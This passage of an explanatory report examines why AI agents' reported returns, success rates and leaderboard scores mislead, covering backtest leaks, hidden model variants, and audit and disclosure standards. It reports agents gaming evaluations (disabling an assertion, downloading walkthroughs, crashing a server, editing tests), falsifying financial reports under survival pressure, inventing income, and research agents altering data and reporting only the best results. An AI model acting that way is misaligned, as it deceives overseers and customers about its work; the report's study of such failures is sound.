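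A better check is to change the future and see whether the agent's inputs change. Wang replays a recorded run on copies of the market in which everything after a cutoff day is random. If anything shown to the agent before the cutoff differs, future information has leaked. The agents decided only on every fifth trading day, and when the cutoff fell between decisions, the check missed every one-day leak Wang planted in the 2026 runs. When Wang moved the cutoffs to decision days, the check caught all 48 planted leaks across the three test periods.

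Even if a trading test gives a model only news published before each trade, the model may remember from training what prices did next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is within the range of chance.

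The effect of such memories on returns is less clear. Showing Luna the real company names didn't improve its forecasts. Across models, runs with real names earned 1.3 points more than runs with disguised ones, but those agents also held more of the market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, cites a study in which agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the training cutoff. This drop may reflect the loss of useful memories, but the market also changes after a cutoff, and as Xu and colleagues note, a decline alone can't separate the two causes.

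A cleaner comparison uses models trained only on text from before each test year. One such model in the survey had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models. If the restricted model is otherwise as capable, between 54% and 62% of the ordinary models' apparent skill was real. Prompting a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't give the same protection. In other work that Ren and colleagues describe, a model reading company calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk even with that instruction.

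### Costs that the return leaves out

Each trade costs money through commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and, for large orders, the order's own effect on the price. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) puts the cost of buying and then selling at 10 to 20 basis points. A strategy that buys and sells every trading day, about 250 times a year, would lose roughly 25 to 50 percentage points of return a year to these costs. The survey lists several headline results that leave them out, including a 405% return over three years for a system called HedgeAgents.

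Costs can also reduce or eliminate a modest edge. Wang found that Luna's scores for the tone of headlines had a small but statistically significant relation to the next day's returns. However, 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed every day, and a cost of just 2.7 basis points per side would have wiped out the profit. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system modelled on the departments of a trading firm, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

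Simulated accounts usually understate these costs. Most agents in Barton and colleagues' second fleet traded pretend money at live prices. Their orders always filled at the current price, and they never paid funding, the periodic charge that traders on such markets pay one another for holding a position. The fleet still lost about $217,000 over seven weeks. It would have lost $148,000 even without fees, so fees weren't the main reason.

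### Taking a rising market for skill

If an agent keeps all its money in stocks and the market rises 12%, it will earn about 12% without making a single good choice. Finance researchers separate this effect from skill with a regression. Wang's version is

agent's return − safe return = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + error.

The market term is the return of the S&P 500 above the safe rate. The other three are the extra returns of small companies, growth-oriented technology stocks and recent winners. The β values measure how strongly the agent's returns follow each factor, and α (alpha) is the average return that these exposures don't explain.

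Wang ran six models on three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. At the median, exposure to the four factors accounted for 78% of a run's return, measured by the absolute size of the return's parts. In 2022, the models held only 44% of their money in stocks on average, and all six lost less than the S&P 500 fund, which fell 18.6%. A table of returns alone would make them look like careful stock pickers.

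A single run without a significant alpha is weak evidence against skill, because a year of data leaves a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points on a yearly alpha. An agent would need to beat the return explained by its exposures by about 14 points to reach significance. The average alpha over all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any average edge is probably too small to be useful. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same sector on the same day. Agents without skill would average the 50th percentile, and these averaged the 54th.

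The models were small or mid-sized, and each made its decisions from one prompt, without tools or a long memory. A stronger system with its own data could do better. The result is a reason for caution about agents that read public prices and news, and about any operator who reports only those agents' returns. A prompt rule that told Luna to hold more cash in uncertain markets cut its share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points but didn't improve its choice of stocks. In a falling market, the effect of that rule would look like an improvement in skill.

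Longer tests support the same conclusion. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) present FINSABER, a system for backtesting over two decades that includes companies that have since left the market. They first repeated FinMem's published test, which covered six months and a few famous stocks. FinMem's published gain on Tesla was 61.8%, but their reruns, which included trading fees, gained 19.9% with one OpenAI model and 5.3% with another. When they extended the period by two months, FinMem's published gain of 23% on Microsoft became a loss of 22%, which Nguyen and Pham consider consistent with overfitting.

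They then tested FinMem and a second agent, FinAgent, on stocks drawn from the S&P 500's historical membership between 2004 and 2024. On randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, FinAgent 0.09 and FinMem −0.25. Neither agent had a significant alpha in the tests that measured it. Averaged over several ways of choosing stocks, both trailed buying and holding in good years and in bad ones:

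| Kind of year | Buy and hold | FinAgent | FinMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 up 20% or more | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| S&P 500 down 20% or more | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.97 |

The models behind these agents had probably been trained on text about much of the period, which should have helped the agents, so their poor results are stronger evidence that they lacked skill. But FINSABER tested only two agents, both built on models that are now old, and each traded one stock at a time instead of managing a portfolio.

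### How much the published studies document

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies from 2022 to 2026 for six things a reader would need in order to trust a reported return. The first five were the timing of the study's information, what its models might remember, how it chose its stocks, its trading costs, and how it selected the version it reported. No study fully documented any of these that applied to it. Among the studies where each criterion applied, 11 of 16 gave no relevant information about model memory and seven of 14 gave none about costs. No study corrected for the number of versions tried. The sixth was whether a study reported results from more than one kind of market. The review is inconsistent about how many studies met this standard, with four in its text and six in its table.

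These counts describe missing evidence, and a poorly documented study may still have a sound result. The reviewers picked the 18 studies to cover different designs, so the shares don't estimate how common the gaps are in the whole field. The test periods were also short. Of ten studies that used real market prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test lasting at least a year. A short test in a favourable market can produce very high figures. TradingAgents reported Sharpe ratios between 5.6 and 8.2 from three months of 2024, which Nguyen and Pham attribute to a rising market.

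### What live trading fixes

Several groups now run live arenas, in which models trade as prices and news arrive. The models can't get news early or have memorized the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. Trading live with real money also includes the true costs. Many arenas only simulate the trades, though. Two of them, LiveTradeBench and DeepFund, leave out fees, and LiveTradeBench also leaves out the gap between buying and selling prices.

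LiveTradeBench's remaining weakness is its small amount of data. The test lasted 50 trading days, about a fifth of a year, so a yearly Sharpe ratio calculated from it has a standard error of roughly 2.2. If six models without any skill traded independently for that long, we would expect the best ratio among them to be almost 3. Researchers can't reduce this uncertainty by running the test again, because each day happens only once. For the same reason, they can compare a model released next year with the old ones only by running all of them again over the same new days.

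Selection continues after trading goes live. An operator can start twenty accounts and advertise one, or end a trial while it is ahead. Models enter and leave the public rankings, and Xu and colleagues warn that people who keep checking a ranking are selecting again each time. A broker can confirm what one account earned, but finding the other nineteen requires a record of every account the operator opened. Reports of live results still need to separate market exposure from alpha, since a live agent gains from a rising market just as a simulated one does.

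### Do agents misstate their own returns?

In all these cases, the figures came from software that recorded the trades, and people decided how to test the agents and what to report. No published experiment appears to directly compare the returns an agent claims with what its account earned. Ren and colleagues found that research on trading agents rarely examines an agent's books and records, where a difference between the two would show up.

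In the closest experiment, from *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026), two simulated traders work for ten rounds under a manager who never sees their trades. Each trader tells the manager what position it holds, and any difference from the position the simulator records counts as misreporting. The experiment varies the pressure on the traders. At the highest level, the firm's founder announces that whoever is in last place will lose capital every round until results improve. With little change, this design could also test reported returns, by asking each trader for its profit.

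*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tests whether an agent whose own survival is under threat will falsify the annual reports it writes for a company, which cover 2020 to 2024. In one example, the agent recognized that the company faced a loss, overwrote the file of raw figures and reported a net profit of $261,000. An agent that can edit the accounts in this way could do the same to its own trading record, unless someone else keeps a copy.

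There is also some evidence from agents in use. Barton and colleagues report that agents in their second fleet invented funding income, although the simulated exchange never paid any. These false statements about their own earnings could come from confusion as easily as from an attempt to look better, since agents on the real exchange do receive such payments. The laboratory reconstructs profits from the recorded trades rather than accepting the agents' own figures.

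## When do success rates and test results mislead?

To calculate an agent's success rate, someone has to decide which runs count as attempts and what the agent must do to pass. Those decisions can change the rate by twenty percentage points even when every entry in the log is accurate.

### What counts as an attempt

Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks once each. It completes 60, gets 20 wrong, runs out of time on 12 and refuses 8. The operator then lets it retry the 40 it didn't complete, and it completes 15 of those.

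| How the operator counts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every try, including retries | 75 of 140 | 54% |
| First try, all tasks | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| First try, without refusals | 60 of 92 | 65% |
| First try, without refusals or timeouts | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Best of up to two tries, all tasks | 75 of 100 | 75% |

Two of these rates are 75%, for unrelated reasons. The last one assumes that somebody notices each failure and restarts the agent, which is reasonable if a program checks the work but not if the first sign of failure is a customer's complaint. The other 75% assumes that the agent will never refuse or run out of time in use. When tasks are scored instead of marked pass or fail, the operator also chooses which score to report. If an agent scores 55, 70 and 62 on three tries, the operator could report the first score (55), the last (62) or the best (70).

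Whether to count a refusal as a failure depends on what the success rate is meant to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists refusals among the reasons that scores understate capability, since a model that declines a task might have been able to do it. But a customer who needs the task done is no better off with a refusal than with a failed attempt. Timeouts make the success rate depend on the time limit. The same paper cites tests in which small gains in efficiency produced large gains in accuracy because more runs finished before the cutoff.

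Sometimes the test itself is faulty. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues collected, a scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. In another, a different benchmark underestimated Opus 4.5 by 17% because its answer ranges were too strict.

### At least once, or every time

Two standard measures make the number of tries explicit. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*,

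pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

An agent that succeeds half the time has a 96.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (pass@5), but only a 3.1% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Pass@k suits work where a quick, reliable check can identify a successful attempt, as a proof checker can. Pass^k is better for customer service, where every failure reaches a customer.

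A single-try rate doesn't determine either measure, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half, its single-try rate is also 50%, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50% too. Researchers therefore run each task several times. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, they estimate pass^k for that task as the share of all possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded:

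C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 6 successes in 8 runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%, because only one of the 28 pairs consists of two failures. Averaging over the tasks gives the published figure.

Kirgis and colleagues examined pass^5 for 13 models on the airline part of tau-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service simulation that Advani used. The average was 20.8%. They then read the logs, starting with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The average pass^5 was 40.0% on the remaining 25 tasks, so it was under 2% on the faulty ones.

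The researchers checked each excluded task by hand, so the correction is probably sound for those tasks. But a search that starts from failures is better at finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. An operator who quietly dropped the tasks its agent kept failing would raise the agent's score in the same way.

A pass rate also doesn't show what kind of failure occurred. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but in tasks where customers pressed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

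### Choosing a version before publication

Developers can also select among models, much as a researcher can pick the best of many trading strategies. The best-known case is on Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

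Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were testing many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena at once and didn't have to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so the size of Meta's advantage is unknown. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

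To show that luck alone could raise a model's score, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports submitting two identical copies of one model to LMArena's leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That's correct, but a developer who can submit twice and keep the higher score benefits from the noise.

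The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) supports the lower figure. Using real Arena matches, it projects a gain of 10 points from choosing the best of 27 variants with 3,464 votes each. A 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the time, so luck probably gave Meta a small advantage at most.

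These estimates cover only luck, and variants also differ in quality. Singh's team submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair answer if the public then gets the winning model, but with Llama 4 it didn't, at least at first. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model on the leaderboard was customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena also announced that it would add the downloadable version.

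Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated April 30, 2026, marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. Developers who offer a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the released version. But they may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Neither this policy nor *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of it, requires them to publish the number of variants or the losing scores. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published and for a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time.

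New votes only gradually correct a score that started too high by luck. If a model enters with 3,000 votes that overstate its score by 10 points and the site keeps them, the score will still be about 5 points too high after 3,000 new votes. Arena also has a growing commercial interest in testing. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June.

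Outsiders can't correct a score for hidden variants if they don't know how many there were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) instead calculates how many there could be before a published lead loses statistical support. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies tend to get the same questions right, so choosing the best one inflates the score less. In the paper's scenarios, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Hidden selection hardly mattered on the Open LLM Leaderboard, an older public ranking, because most leads were already too small. Of 394 claims that one model beat the next in rank, 391 lacked statistical support before any correction for selection.

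The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if nobody hides anything, because the leading model is ahead partly by happening to suit the chosen tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which 173 models had scores. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on the full set. After scaling for sample size, they estimated that the 79.2% shared by the two leaders was about 0.9 percentage points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the record score during 2025 were smaller than that.

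The method also worked in a direct test. The researchers ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The winner's error averaged 2.38 points, and the correction reduced it to 0.73. An error of 0.9 points is minor for a buyer, but it matters more to someone choosing between the first and second models, since Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13.

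### Passing the test without doing the task

All these calculations assume that a pass means the agent did the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its old evaluation logs for exceptions. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. A language model searched the transcripts, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating.

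Some agents looked up the answers to test problems. In Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, an agent has to break into a system or examine its files to find a secret string. Many of the puzzles come from old competitions whose solutions are online, and GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the string's format and submitted what it found. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, o3 twice fetched a newer version of the software that already included the fix. The test environment can also contain the answer, as CAISI learned when agents found a Cybench solution in a configuration file.

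Other agents satisfied the grader in ways its designers hadn't intended. In one task, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail (an assertion is a check that stops a program when something is wrong). The model disabled the assertion instead of fixing the bug, and the tests passed. In CVE-Bench, agents must exploit a particular known vulnerability, but in some tasks the grader only checks whether the target server has stopped responding. GPT-4o sent the server endless random data until it went down.

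Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, about the same share on SWE-bench Verified (counting both kinds of cheating), and 4.8% on CVE-Bench. These are shares of all logs, including failures, so the share of successes that were false is higher. If a fifth of the CVE-Bench attempts were scored as successes, about a quarter of those successes would have been cheats. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases.

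Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Agents edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified to change the expected output or skip failing tests, and o4-mini did so in eight of 498 tasks. None of these edits helped, because the scoring program restores the original tests before grading. A company's own project may not restore them, so an agent that edits a test there can report that all tests pass, and anyone who reruns them will get the same result.

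A genuine test can also fail to support an agent's claim. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. The tests check whether the code behaves correctly in selected cases, while maintainers also care whether it is readable and easy to change. An agent could accurately report that the rejected solutions pass the tests, but not that they are ready to merge.

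Kirgis and colleagues argue for reading logs to find such cases, even if an agent that finds a shortcut has still succeeded, because a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere. A published walkthrough helps an agent solve an old puzzle, but there is no walkthrough for a new system that nobody has broken into yet. They concede that better tests would remove many shortcuts, but doubt that designers can foresee them all. Long logs need a language model to read them, which brings back some of the problems of automated grading. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one defined behaviour in a transcript is easier than doing the whole task, and that evaluators can check a sample of the model's verdicts by hand.

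### Research systems that choose their own evidence

An agent that runs its own experiments can choose the data, the test and the result to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. In May 2026, *Science* published an article based on this paper, "AI Agents May Be Skilled Researchers—But Not Always Honest Ones". According to the article's opening, which Library Learning Space (2026) reproduces, two automated research systems had made up data and run experiments several times while reporting only the best outcome.

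The researchers invented a task so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training. A program must learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a program that had learned the true rule would score only about 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would show that something had gone wrong.

Researchers ran Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 20 times each to check whether they trained on the test data. Neither did. But Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data in one run and generated its own dataset in another, and it didn't disclose this in either paper. The AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced the data in five runs, and reported an accuracy of 97% or more in four of them. It disclosed the change in only some of its papers.

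NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, relaying the *Science* article, says the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The paper by Luo and colleagues is more cautious. In the log for Agent Laboratory's invented dataset, the stated reason is faster training or prototyping, and the paper attributes the behaviour of The AI Scientist v2 to internal feedback that favours convenient ways to score well. However, *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites log studies of such systems in which agents invented placeholder data after a run failed, then reported results as though the analysis had worked.

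Researchers should choose between candidate experiments using validation data and look at the test data only once, at the end. Luo's team tested for selective reporting using five candidates from each of 20 projects. Each project's candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. The team then reversed the order of the test scores, left everything else unchanged, and had each system's own selection step choose again, ten times per project.

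| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original → reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% → 43.5% | 82.0% → 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% → 10.0% | 0% → 49.0% |

After the reversal, the candidate in the bottom row had the best test score, and The AI Scientist v2 chose it about half the time. This is a form of p-hacking, trying many analyses and reporting the one that looks best. It happens partly because the software shows test scores to the step that chooses what to report, a flaw developers could fix by withholding the scores from that step. The experiment exaggerates the conflict between validation and test scores, so it shows that the selection is biased but doesn't measure how much a typical published result is inflated.

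The AI Scientist v2 also favoured easy benchmarks. When it was asked to pick four of 20 benchmarks and shown only their names, 18.0% of its choices came from the easiest fifth. That share rose to 47.1% when it was also shown the best previous score on each. The researchers found no sign that either system chose its performance measure to make its results look better.

They then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect these problems in 200 projects per type of fault, half of which had the fault. Given only the finished paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. Accuracy rose to 74.0% when it also had the logs and code. It caught 32% of the cases of selective reporting from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code.

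That is a large improvement, but the auditor still flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, only about 22% of the auditor's flags would be correct. The researchers also planted some of the faults by hand and altered the logs to match, which may have made them easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A better auditor would help only if it could find the evidence. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), auditors using a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed false claims because the evidence against them was scattered across separate experiments in the trace.

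Newer research systems still have these problems. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports on a December 2026 assessment of 135 papers written by nine agents. Reviewers found integrity defects in 114 of them, and only three agents produced any paper that passed. Counts like this depend heavily on the reviewer. *Beyond fabrication* surveyed earlier work in October 2026 and found no study that had checked reviewers' verdicts claim by claim against labels from people who didn't know the verdicts.

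Some agents have done better. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese-language article from Nature Portfolio, describes a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 that attempted the research questions of two existing papers. The system noticed its own fabrications and didn't exploit loopholes, although the original authors gave its papers only 2 and 1 out of 6 for other reasons. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which agents shared their studies and reviewed one another's work. Of the 62 agents that took part in its first stage, 20 posted a total of 32 corrections to their own work before publishing it. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them.

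## What should a truthful track record state?

If an operator advertises that an agent "completes 90% of its tasks" without stating the period, the agent's version or what counts as a task, nobody can check the claim. If a customer points to a failed run, the operator can answer that it was the wrong kind of task or happened too late to count.

Zhao and colleagues propose a minimum for such claims. They call a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things: the policy the agent is supposed to meet, including its version; the actions and period covered; the records that would settle the claim and who writes each one; and the rule for reaching a verdict from those records. The auditor must be able to obtain the records, and the claimant must fix all four elements before anyone reaches a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of them. The idea comes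 from accountancy, where an auditor checks that suitable criteria and obtainable evidence exist before accepting a job.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao and colleagues constructed a teaching example in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. They rewrite this to say that in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm was covered by a permission that named the recipient and the attachment, and that a signed-in person had approved beforehand. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway each write a separate log. The new claim is narrower, but a reader can now see its limits. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve a batch at once.

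The claim is supported if evidence shows that the records capture every email in scope and that every email complied. A single proven violation contradicts it. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

One of the emails went to a press address. The agent's chat window had logged a confirmation, but the server had no matching permission. If the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have given permission, this email contradicts the whole claim, even if other records are missing. For another email, the firm had lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage. A permission may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake, though losing the log is itself a fault. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method helps auditors reach correct verdicts.

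Their rule covers claims that every action met a policy, but the same verdicts also work for success rates. Suppose the operator in the 200-task example has lost the records of the 50 abandoned tasks, so nobody knows how they ended. An outside check has confirmed 120 successes, and the other 30 tasks certainly failed. The true success rate is between 60%, if all 50 failed, and 85%, if all 50 succeeded.

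| Claim about the 200 tasks | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completed at least 55% | Supported | The confirmed successes alone make 60% |
| The agent completed at least 80% | Undecidable | The true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 85% |
| The agent completed at least 90% | Contradicted | The 30 known failures limit the rate to 85% |

These verdicts depend on the 200 being right. A signed log alone can't establish that, because a signature protects the entries in a log but can't reveal missing ones.

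Before they start logging, operators also have to consider which claims the log may need to support. *Auditable Agents* proves that one missing field can leave a rule undecidable no matter how many events the log contains. For example, if a harness doesn't store the model's version with each run, nobody can later calculate separate success rates for the old and new versions.

For claims about test scores, Zhao and colleagues ask for the version tested, results for each source of data, and a trivial baseline. They illustrate the need with their own benchmark, CatchBench, part of which tests methods for spotting agents with more access than their tasks require. One set of rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, where misses and false alarms both lower the score. That is only slightly better than flagging every agent, which scores 0.601. The rules' scores also ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across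 six sources of data, and on two of them the rules did slightly worse than flagging every agent.

### What investment firms have to show

The investment industry has had decades to write rules against firms advertising only their best accounts. The main set is CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Firms* (2019). Compliance is voluntary, but a firm can claim it only after meeting all the applicable requirements, and can't claim to comply "except for" some of them.

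The rules center on the composite, a group of portfolios that a firm manages with similar strategies. The firm reports the return of the whole group, weighted by the money in each portfolio. Several of the rules have counterparts for agents.

| GIPS rule | Problem it addresses | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| A composite includes every portfolio that meets its definition | Selective reporting | Count every run of the stated kind |
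| Closed portfolios stay in the composite's past results | Survivorship bias | Keep failed and abandoned runs |
| A firm can't apply a new definition to past results | Redrawing a category after seeing how it did | Fix the kinds of task before the first run |
| A firm can't link actual results to theoretical ones | Passing off tests as real experience | Keep benchmark scores apart from customers' work |
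| Discontinued composites stay on the firm's list for at least five years | Quietly dropping a failed strategy | List retired agents too |

A firm must also make every reasonable effort to give its report to all prospective clients, not only those it expects to impress. It must deduct trading costs from its returns, and it may not scale up a return from less than a year to a yearly figure. Several of the short trading tests described earlier would break this last rule.

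Some of the rules would do harm if an operator copied them without thinking. A composite includes a portfolio only for measurement periods in which the firm managed it from start to finish. If a firm measures returns monthly and a client leaves on the 20th, the composite leaves out those last 20 days. The reader loses little if the portfolio lasted for years. But an abandoned run has no complete period, so an operator who applied the rule to tasks would drop all 50 abandoned runs and get 80% again.

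The rules also require firms to include accounts that pay fees, but make including other accounts optional. An operator could start twenty trading agents with its own money, close nineteen and offer the remaining one to customers, and GIPS would not require it to include the nineteen in any composite. Human fund managers can do this too, but starting another agent costs far less than hiring another manager.

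The hardest problem is deciding when an agent stops being the same agent. GIPS has a rule for a similar situation, when one firm takes over another's track record. The acquiring firm may link the two track records only if it employs substantially all the people who made the investment decisions, their decision process remains substantially intact and independent, it has the supporting records, and there is no gap between the two track records. If there is a gap, the firm can only show the earlier results separately.

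An agent's model is the closest equivalent to a decision maker, and its prompt and tools are the closest equivalent to a decision process. Under a strict reading, every new model would therefore start a new record. Operators replace models every few months, so few would have a long record, whereas GIPS requires five years of results and eventually ten. Gencay calculates that it takes about eleven years to distinguish a moderately skilled trading strategy from luck, and no model is likely to stay in use that long.

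A loose reading is also a problem, because it would credit an old model's successes to a new model that nobody has tested. It's also hard to say which changes create a new agent. Correcting a typo in the prompt hardly does, but Wang found that adding a one-sentence instruction to hold more cash can change the agent's share in stocks by 30 percentage points. The operator may not notice a change if the developer updates the model without changing its name.

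The most practical approach is probably for the operator to log every change and publish separate results from before and after each important one. Readers can add the numbers together if they think a change was trivial, but they can't recover the separate results if the operator publishes only the total.

### Extracts and hypothetical results

Some of these requirements are law for advertisements by investment advisers in the United States. Figures like 36 out of 40 correspond to "extracted performance" in the marketing rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in December 2020. The term covers the results of a subset of investments taken from a portfolio. An adviser who advertises such results must also provide the results of the whole portfolio, or offer to do so promptly.

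The SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026), a set of staff answers with no legal force, covers advisers who want to show the return on an extract from a portfolio only before fees. The staff won't recommend action against them if they label that return clearly and show the whole portfolio's return, before and after fees, at least as prominently and over a period that includes the extract's entire period. An operator held to the same standard could still advertise 36 out of 40, but would have to show 120 out of 200 at least as prominently.

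The rule also limits the choice of dates. An advertisement that gives the performance of a portfolio other than a private fund must cover one-, five- and ten-year periods, or the portfolio's whole life if it is younger. The periods must normally end no earlier than the last calendar year-end, which prevents an adviser from ending the record at an earlier high point.

Hypothetical performance is any result that none of an adviser's actual portfolios achieved, such as a backtest. An adviser may advertise it only if they have policies meant to ensure that it's relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals, and give that audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations. The SEC staff note that an extract drawn from several portfolios may also count as hypothetical, presumably because it may be a combination no client ever held. An operator who published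 a combined success rate for the best runs of three different agents would be doing something similar.

These requirements would fill many of the gaps in published results for trading agents, but only when the adviser knows what to disclose. Researchers who match evening headlines to that day's closing price usually don't realize they have given the agent news from after the close, so they wouldn't list this among their assumptions. The rule also doesn't apply to a software company that advertises how many bugs its agent fixes.

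### Committing to the count in advance

Scientists use preregistration as a more general defence against choosing results afterwards. Before collecting data, a researcher deposits a dated plan with a registry, stating the hypothesis, the number of participants, the main outcome and the analysis. Researchers can still try other analyses, but readers can see that those weren't part of the plan. If the registry is public, readers can also find studies that began but never produced a paper, which helps reduce survivorship bias.

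There is some evidence that registration changes what gets published. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers were registering their trials and main outcomes, only 2 did. Medical trials changed in other ways over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

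The operator in the 200-task example could have posted a plan before the first task, saying that the agent would attempt the next 200 tasks in the queue, an outside tester would check them, abandoned tasks would count as failures, and the operator would publish the result whatever it was. Anyone could then see that the 80% and 90% figures departed from the plan. For a trading strategy, naming a single version in advance also removes the need to correct for the number of trials, as the deflated Sharpe ratio does.

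Preregistration, however, works best when it is difficult to run the study first and register it afterwards. That is difficult for a five-year medical trial, but an agent can finish a hundred experiments in an afternoon, and its operator can register the best one that evening. The date on the plan shows when the plan existed, but not whether someone had already seen the results. So preregistration is much more convincing for future results, such as next month's share prices or bugs that customers haven't reported yet, than for a backtest or a public benchmark. An operator can also easily register fifty plans and publicize only the one that worked, unless the registry lists all of that operator's plans together.

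### Why operators don't volunteer bad results

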